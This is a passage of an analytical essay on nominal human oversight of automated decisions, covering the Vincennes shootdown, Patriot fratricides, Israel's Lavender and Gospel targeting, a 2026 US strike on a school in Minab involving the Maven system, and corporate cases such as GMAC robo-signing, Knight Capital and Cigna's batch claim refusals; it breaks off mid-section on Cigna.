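On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was nearby, in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis system detected the plane 47 nautical miles away, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes later. He had known of a possible threat for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

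By then most of the air-defence team believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator checking its identification signal had picked up a military code. He had set the equipment to the area around the airport, and it did not follow the plane automatically, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The military code appeared only once, while the airliner kept sending the code the control tower had assigned. One officer suggested the plane might be commercial, but it remained labelled an F-14.

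When the plane was 12 to 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing and his own console would have shown that. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He said of the men who had reported the dive, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers did not usually work from his own readout, and the large screens he watched could not display altitude in real time.

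This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the adviser trusted familiar colleagues over correct information from a machine. But the equipment also contributed to the mistake, because a misleading signal prompted the mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14 and the screens did not show its altitude.

Rogers had the formal authority to fire, and he exercised judgment. When his adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the plane was giving off no signals typical of an attacker. He also sought the agreement of the admiral commanding the task force, who told him to warn the aircraft first. But the ship had told the admiral that the plane was an F-14, so his agreement was no check on the misidentification.

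Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. The report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, a correct reading might not have saved the airliner. The nearby frigate USS *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle, judged the same plane non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. That suggests a crew under less pressure could have reached the right answer in the time available.

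Hardly anyone answered for the deaths. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the secretary of defense agreed. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He had also given the public the first official account, in which the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this account with the inquiry's findings. Crowe therefore helped decide whether the crew was culpable after his own first account had been wrong.

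Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits the press coverage of the Vincennes better than it fits the disciplinary outcome. Time reported, based on leaks, that the sailors had been blamed rather than Aegis, but the Pentagon then cleared the sailors. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the dead, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

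### Patriot crews who trusted a wrong label

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground, trusted their system when it was wrong. The batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft in March and April, killing three crew members aboard, Fox News reported. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, although they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as both kinds of missile. A battery with no orders to shoot at aircraft could therefore shoot one down because the software had misclassified the aircraft.

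The Board's public summary does not explain how the software made that mistake, but the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary on the lost Tornado jet partly does. Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, and its criteria were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it descended towards its base. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

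The Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". The crew's role was to watch the display and step in if they doubted the software, though their training had taught them to trust it. This design makes sense when dozens of missiles are arriving at once, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Those numbers show why a very reliable classifier was still dangerous. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%. But if the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of those targets were friendly. Trainers could truthfully tell a crew that the software almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and the crew could still face a substantial chance that a particular warning was false. To judge a warning, the crew needed to know what share of such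 warnings were false, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

They also lacked a good second source of information. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", which did not surprise the Board because it had done the same in many training exercises. Links to other radars were weak, and a battery could be "very much alone". The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors.

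The public summary blames no individual, and the full report is classified. The summary's recommendations mostly concern choices made long before the launches, such as how to train crews and whether to fix a known fault. The crew members may have had formal authority over their missiles, but they had little influence over those choices.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Gaza

Israel's military has publicised its use of software to find targets. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that in the 2021 fighting a new AI-based centre generated 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had once produced about 50 a year. On 2 November 2023, less than a month after the Hamas attack that began the war, the military said that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, helped "to produce targets at a fast pace". The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war,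 or about 430 a day.

The more serious claims come mainly from anonymous sources. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel recommended buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. One source who worked in the target centre said staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said that under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", the army could strike any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths.

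+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program, Lavender, that learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, after staff had checked several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

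In June 2024, the Israeli military published its own description of how it approves targets, which it last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). According to this description, an intelligence analyst identifies each target after independently examining the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

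| Claim in *‘Lavender’* | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name and checked only that the person was male | One unnamed senior officer gave the time; several described the check | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| About 10% of the people marked were not militants | Unnamed officers, citing an internal sample | It gives no error rate, and says the tools can't be the sole basis for a target |
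| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant | Two unnamed officers, who gave different limits | Commanders assess each strike individually, never by category |
| Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets | One unnamed senior officer | Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack |

The officers' accounts don't fully agree. Some said the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two.

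A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted in late 2024, supports parts of the story. Its sources, also mostly unnamed, described a percentage score for each person. They said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, then cut this to one when the war began. At times the only confirmation needed was that the target was male. But they also said vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was probably not the general rule. Some of them may also have spoken to +972.

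The military's denial mostly describes rules, which officers can ignore. Its claim about prediction is harder to accept because, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an officer who led an intelligence unit's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said in footage obtained by +972. He did not name Lavender, and he also insisted that people made the final decisions.

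Later publications have not settled the dispute. Sylvia (2025), in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids for building target profiles that the military then analyses. Trabucco and Larsen also treat them as decision support, but their interviewees were Danish and American experts. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. None of these sources establishes how long officers spent on each name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, and there is no public sign that it has.

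### Decisions above the approver

If the officers described the process accurately, the person checking a name in Gaza had less influence over the result than Rogers had over his missiles. Others had already decided who counted as a militant, set the threshold, accepted the error rate and decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the rules people had set rather than with malfunctioning machines. He also warned against jumping to conclusions.

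One of +972's sources gave the example of a house that contains one suspected junior militant and ten civilians. An officer could approve a strike on it with an allowance of 15 civilians but would have to reject it with an allowance of five. Another source said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, that this made attacks on family homes very difficult, and that commanders then raised it again.

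The threshold matters as much. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people score above it and 90% of them are militants. If the army lowers it and adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants, the error rate for the whole list rises from 10% to about 24%. A check made before the change would then understate the list's error rate. Whether a name is correct also depends on who counts as a militant, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

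The senior officer who described the 20-second checks said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Confirming that a person is male would catch almost none of these mistakes. In the terms used earlier, the check barely changed *d*, the chance of preventing a mistake, so threatening the officer with punishment would have achieved little. The same officer defended the system by saying that the machine worked "coldly", whereas he and his colleagues had lost people on 7 October. The *Vincennes* case shows that it is reasonable to worry about judgment under stress, but someone still has to catch the machine's errors.

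The shortage of time for checking names was partly the army's choice. According to the Post's investigation, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If they had spent eight hours a day only on checking names, they could have given an hour to each of 37,000 names in about 15 days. They had other work, and an hour might not have been enough, but the army could also have attacked fewer people. One of +972's sources said that he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. So senior commanders did not always hold the real authority, and anyone who could add names in bulk had more of it than the person who checked them one at a time.

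Senior commanders may also have had no reason to check findings more closely. The Post's sources said intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. None of these accounts names an officer who was held accountable when a person was wrongly marked.

### Records that could settle the dispute

An investigator with access to the military's records could test both versions. For each target, the military would need to produce the score and threshold at the time, the material the analyst opened, the evidence from sources other than Lavender, and the civilian-casualty estimate with the limit then in force. The *Vincennes* recordings let investigators compare in a similar way what a person reported with what the equipment showed.

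The rejections would be especially useful to an investigator. If analysts rejected nearly all the women Lavender marked and almost none of the men, they were probably checking only for sex. If they also rejected men, and recorded reasons such as a phone that had changed hands, they were judging the evidence. The investigator could also compare the dates of threshold changes with the daily number of available targets. If the threshold repeatedly fell when few targets were available and rose when there were many, then who counted as a militant depended on the demand for targets.

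## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab while children were in class. Only the United States was known to be using Tomahawks. By most accounts, people had put the building on an American target list years before the war, whereas the argument over Gaza was about names that software had added to a list. But the US military was also using AI to get through its targets much faster than before, and the Pentagon has not published its investigators' conclusions about AI's part in the strike.

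### What Maven does between detection and strike

The Maven Smart System puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst has to confirm the label. The user then selects the target, and the software lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this.

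Language models let staff query the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Staff used Anthropic's Claude for this during the Iran war, even while the company and the Pentagon were in a dispute over its contract. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the best-known cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. CSIS estimates that the pace of the first 24 hours in Iran, more than 1,000 targets, was ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

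The exercises show that a small team using Maven can move a target through the process as well as a large one did, but not whether it would notice that a ten-year-old record was wrong. They therefore don't establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, gave the best argument for the system. He said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software makes the collecting instant, someone who used to spend 100 minutes on a target can spend all 100 analysing it.

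A headquarters can also use the saved time to strike more targets. If the same staff handled ten times as many targets, each target would still get ten minutes of analysis instead of three. With a hundredth of the staff, as in the exercises, each would get six seconds. Central Command hasn't disclosed how many people reviewed its targets, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened in Iran.

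### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and base as a single compound. In 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The school had had an online presence for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

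The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as part of the base. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Bloomberg reported this in September, according to Erfan's (2026) newsletter summary of its investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Decoder reported that the agency was also late in moving to a new database and did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked about it.

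One part of the US government had recorded that the building had changed, but this had no effect on the part planning the attack. This was a failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking.

Before the war, Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to create coordinates for the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what normally happens next. The base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the military had compiled over decades and that its lawyers could examine. Reviewers would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The crews' final check that a target matches its folder would not have caught the error, because the folder was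 wrong.

Approval by senior commanders was one more chance to stop the strike. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. No public account names the approver or states how long that person had to decide, or whether a warning was attached to the Minab entry itself.

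The missiles struck between about 10.00 and 10.45. Just Security reported three impacts, and said that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and the second hit that room. Other accounts mention two missiles, and a July reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed the number as still unknown. The number matters because a pause between impacts might have given someone time to see the result of the first and call off the rest, unless the whole sequence was fixed in advance.

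Figures for the dead also differ. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave a minimum of 165 in March. A letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026) in October cited a reported toll of 175, including 120 children, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. The Minab prosecutor's final count, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This is probably the best figure, since it is the only one that accounts for everyone by role. It also lists 73 boys among the pupils, although most reports describe a girls' school.

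### Were people or AI to blame?

Many critics initially suspected that AI had picked the school, but former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti on 18 March that it had not. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. Albergotti argues that software would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared the images or searched the internet. Officials had told The New York Times (2026) a week earlier that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime.

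Bloomberg's account came six months later and relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. According to Erfan's summary, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. On 15 October Bloomberg again reported that the investigation cited overreliance on AI.

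| Account | What went wrong | Whose conduct it puts in question |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's sources, March | Analysts missed the school and left an old entry on the list | The people who maintained the target list, and their managers |
| CNN's sources, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | The senior commanders who approved the strikes |
| Bloomberg's sources, September and October | Staff relied too much on AI, while the data was old and few people were left to check for civilians | Also whoever set the pace, cut the reviewers and trained staff to use Maven |

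These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People created the wrong entry, and others may then have trusted software to catch it. "Overreliance" was something the staff did, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes further than the findings. Semafor's account is weaker on what happened in the last days before the strike, because much of it concerns what reviewers would normally have done. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, but they too spoke anonymously about a document the public cannot read.

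The detail about Maven's warnings matters most in this dispute. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an approver checks less when she thinks her adviser is good. Here, some staff seem to have thought that the adviser, Maven, made a check that it did not make. Whether they were careless depends on what they had been told. If they were trained to expect Maven to catch outdated records, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the training. If they were taught that it would not, they have a much weaker excuse. Perhaps nobody had told them anything, and they assumed that a program with so much data would catch outdated records.

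Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the deaths. Adding it wasn't an admission of fault, and American courts generally refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. But the addition suggests that the check was technically possible, perhaps before the war, and raises the question of whether the Pentagon had ever asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces rarely ask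 for such features, "so they don't get them".

### What difference the speed made

Maven could have contributed to the strike without recommending the building. Just Security suggests that a system that took in the old label might have "laundered" it, making it look like fresh analysis. An officer looking at a current map with live video may not think to ask how old an underlying record is.

A faster process also gets through a flawed target list sooner. If five in every 1,000 entries are wrong (an invented figure), a headquarters that strikes 100 targets on the first day has about a 39% chance of hitting at least one wrong place (1 − 0.995^100). One that strikes 1,000 that day should expect to hit about five. The error rate is the same, but the slower headquarters has days to correct the entries it hasn't reached.

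The argument against speed only partly applies to Minab. A naval base is an obvious early target, so a slower campaign might also have hit it on the first day. The military had also had about a decade to correct the entry, without any time pressure from software. The argument is stronger for the final days before the war, when, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed the warnings to have enough targets. Had they needed 100 targets for the opening day rather than 1,000, they could have dropped the doubtful ones or updated those first. Waiting would probably have done little harm, since the building could not move. Oktenli argues at RUSI for making such judgments early, which here would mean checking the target before the war.

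O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was saying that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, some of the pressure on the people who checked targets served no clear military purpose.

Staff cuts are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the strike, though the effects of the two also combined. According to Bloomberg, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from about ten people to one, and no official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, while the House members' letter says it fell from over 30 to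 seven. Part of their job was knowing where the schools were. If a command has a tenth as many of these specialists and ten times as many targets a day, each specialist has a hundred times as many targets to cover. Restoring the staff would have helped even if Maven had stayed the same, and adding a warning to Maven might also have helped on its own.

### An investigation that stays with the command

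President Trump at first said that Iran had hit the school. He then told reporters he was "willing to live with" whatever the Pentagon's report showed (Al-Monitor, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general would investigate. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it", he said, according to FOX 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing*.

The general, whom the Pentagon hasn't named, came from outside Central Command, which gives the inquiry some independence. But the general sent the findings to Central Command in April and the command kept them, so the headquarters that ran the campaign controlled the report on its own mistake. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

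Analysts normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The military finished the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

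A US official told Cohen that the general's inquiry was meant to replace this stage, because the investigators had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. The official also said that the delay since April came from failures that went back years. The argument for independence has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the bad data and would have been examining its own work. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at once, and thought the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025, a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director later lost his job.

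Cohen's sources also said that only a few officers could see what service members had told the general. If so, planners still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon about the strike. In March, more than 45 senators asked what analysis the military had done of the building, the Daily Herald reported, and 121 House members wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths and AI's role in choosing targets. By July, 25 senators were pressing Hegseth and Cooper to finish the investigation and release its findings, according to *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office. On 8 October, House members complained that the department still hadn't publicly accepted responsibility. Most of the signatories were Democrats, who controlled neither chamber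 and so could not normally issue subpoenas on their own.

Congress has more leverage through the annual defence bill. The Senate's draft would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget to get details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. That would address the gap for software like Maven but would not reveal what Maven did on 28 February.

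### The UN's finding and the wait after the election

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that the mission's report was not credible.

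Just Security had been more cautious soon after the strike. It thought the military had probably violated its duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, since anyone could check this fixed site on commercial satellite images. Human Rights Watch (2026) also considered the strike a violation of the laws of war, not a "blameless mistake". But Just Security did not think an honest belief in an old database entry would meet the Rome Statute's test of intent and knowledge. It considered dereliction of duty a more realistic charge, provided a prosecutor could tie the failure to a particular service member.

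CNN's later report about the warnings weakens the case that the strike was an honest mistake. A commander who knows that the data is badly out of date and fires anyway knowingly endangers whoever is in the building. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute is generally read more strictly. The UN mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. So the mission may be right that the failure was worse than negligence, even if a prosecutor couldn't convict anyone for it.

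On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. It appears not to have done so by early December either, and no public account names anyone disciplined for the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon published its inquiry into the *Vincennes* within two months, though nobody was punished.

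In April, Crootof (2026) predicted that Washington would call the strike some kind of "tragic accident", as it had after strikes on a medical facility in 2015 and a family in Kabul in 2021. In June, Trump was asked whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, and he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. In July, he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

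### Documents that would show what happened

Much of this should be possible to establish. The first document to look for is the building's database record, including its history of changes and any warning attached to it on the day of the strike. A warning on that record would count heavily against whoever approved the strike. A general notice that much of the data on Iran was old would count less against the approver and more against the commanders who decided to go ahead with the whole target list.

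Maven's logs should show how the building entered the strike plan and whether any model had recommended or ranked it. They might also show which images the reviewers opened, how long they spent, and whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence. If the entry came straight from the old list and the reviewers examined it without relying on Maven, Semafor's sources were right. The finding of overreliance is right if the general's interviews show that reviewers skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it.

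The training material and Palantir's contract would show whether anyone had promised such a check. The orders for the first day would show who set the number of targets and how much time was left to verify them. Investigators would also need to know how many other entries carried warnings and what happened to each. A few people may be at fault if commanders checked most of those entries and missed this one. If they struck 200 of the flagged targets without checking any, the headquarters had decided to ignore the warnings as a matter of practice.

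## Company procedures that ran without a person judging the case

The Pentagon can keep its records of the Minab strike private, at least for now, but a company that is sued usually has to hand over documents and let lawyers question its employees under oath. Outsiders therefore know in unusual detail how some corporate approvers handled their cases, and several of those approvers hardly looked at the cases.

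### Sworn statements about files nobody had read

In roughly half of American states, a lender that wants to repossess a house has to go to court. It files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. The affidavit takes the place of live testimony, and if the borrower doesn't turn up, it may be the only evidence the judge sees.

Jeffrey Stephan ran the team that processed these documents at GMAC Mortgage, which belonged to Ally Financial. His job was to read them to check that they were accurate and legally justified, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In a June 2010 deposition for a Maine case, Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team verified the facts in them, and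 he did not sign in front of a notary, though the courts required it (ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*). ProPublica has also put his output at 400 documents a day, or one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour day without breaks.

Critics called the practice robo-signing, although it required no automation. Carpenter (2010), in *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, traced the concern to testimony from people who signed for GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. A Chase employee admitted that she had no firsthand knowledge of the documents she signed, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

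Her answer sounds absurd, but a chief financial officer works the same way, and the law expects one to rely on other people when certifying the accounts. An affidavit is different because it is a witness's testimony, and someone who has only heard that others know the facts is not a witness to them.

GMAC said that its procedure was at fault but that the facts in the affidavits were correct. That may well have been true of most of them, since most of the borrowers had stopped paying. But a judge with a stack of near-identical affidavits could not tell which ones were wrong, and neither could GMAC until somebody read the files. Ally halted evictions in 23 states. ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. In one case, an employee proposed swearing that a required document had been lost, when in fact it had never existed. ProPublica could not establish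 whether GMAC ever gave a court that statement.

All of this happened without AI. If approvers sign things unread after a company installs AI, the company can't assume the software is the cause unless it knows how carefully they were reading beforehand.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stephan handled each document, but nobody at Knight Capital approved individual orders. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. US rules instead required Knight to have controls that would stop erroneous orders, to review those controls regularly, and to have its chief executive certify them every year.

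The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight had written new code for the router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

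Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. Over about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

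From 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of employees what became 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit and could not stop the orders. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

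No person could have approved 1,500 trades a second. People could only have exercised judgment earlier, by checking the code when it was installed or by setting an automatic limit that would cut the router off. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. This case is better evidence for early judgment than the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites, because the missing step is easy to identify and would have taken very little effort.

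Knight had also reviewed its controls in advance, but the reviews mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for others like it.

The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required it to state that Knight's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, that the chief executive had not noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees, who also believed that Knight complied, had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar error, and none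 of the nine signers had the wording corrected.

The SEC found the certificate defective because of what it left out. Even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, because the SEC also found that the controls did not meet the rule.

Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law. The SEC considered the company's repairs and cooperation. Its order was against the company alone, but in a later case it charged another broker's chief executive with signing this certificate without knowing the rule (FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*).

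### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The rule covering Knight required a chief executive's signature once a year. In many American states, health insurers must have a doctor review every claim they refuse on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum.

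The investigation described a system at Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it considered each test or treatment necessary. If a doctor billed for a test and the patient's diagnosis was not listed for it, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors. They signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit", one former Cigna doctor said, adding that submitting 50 took about 10 seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, including 121,000 refused by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

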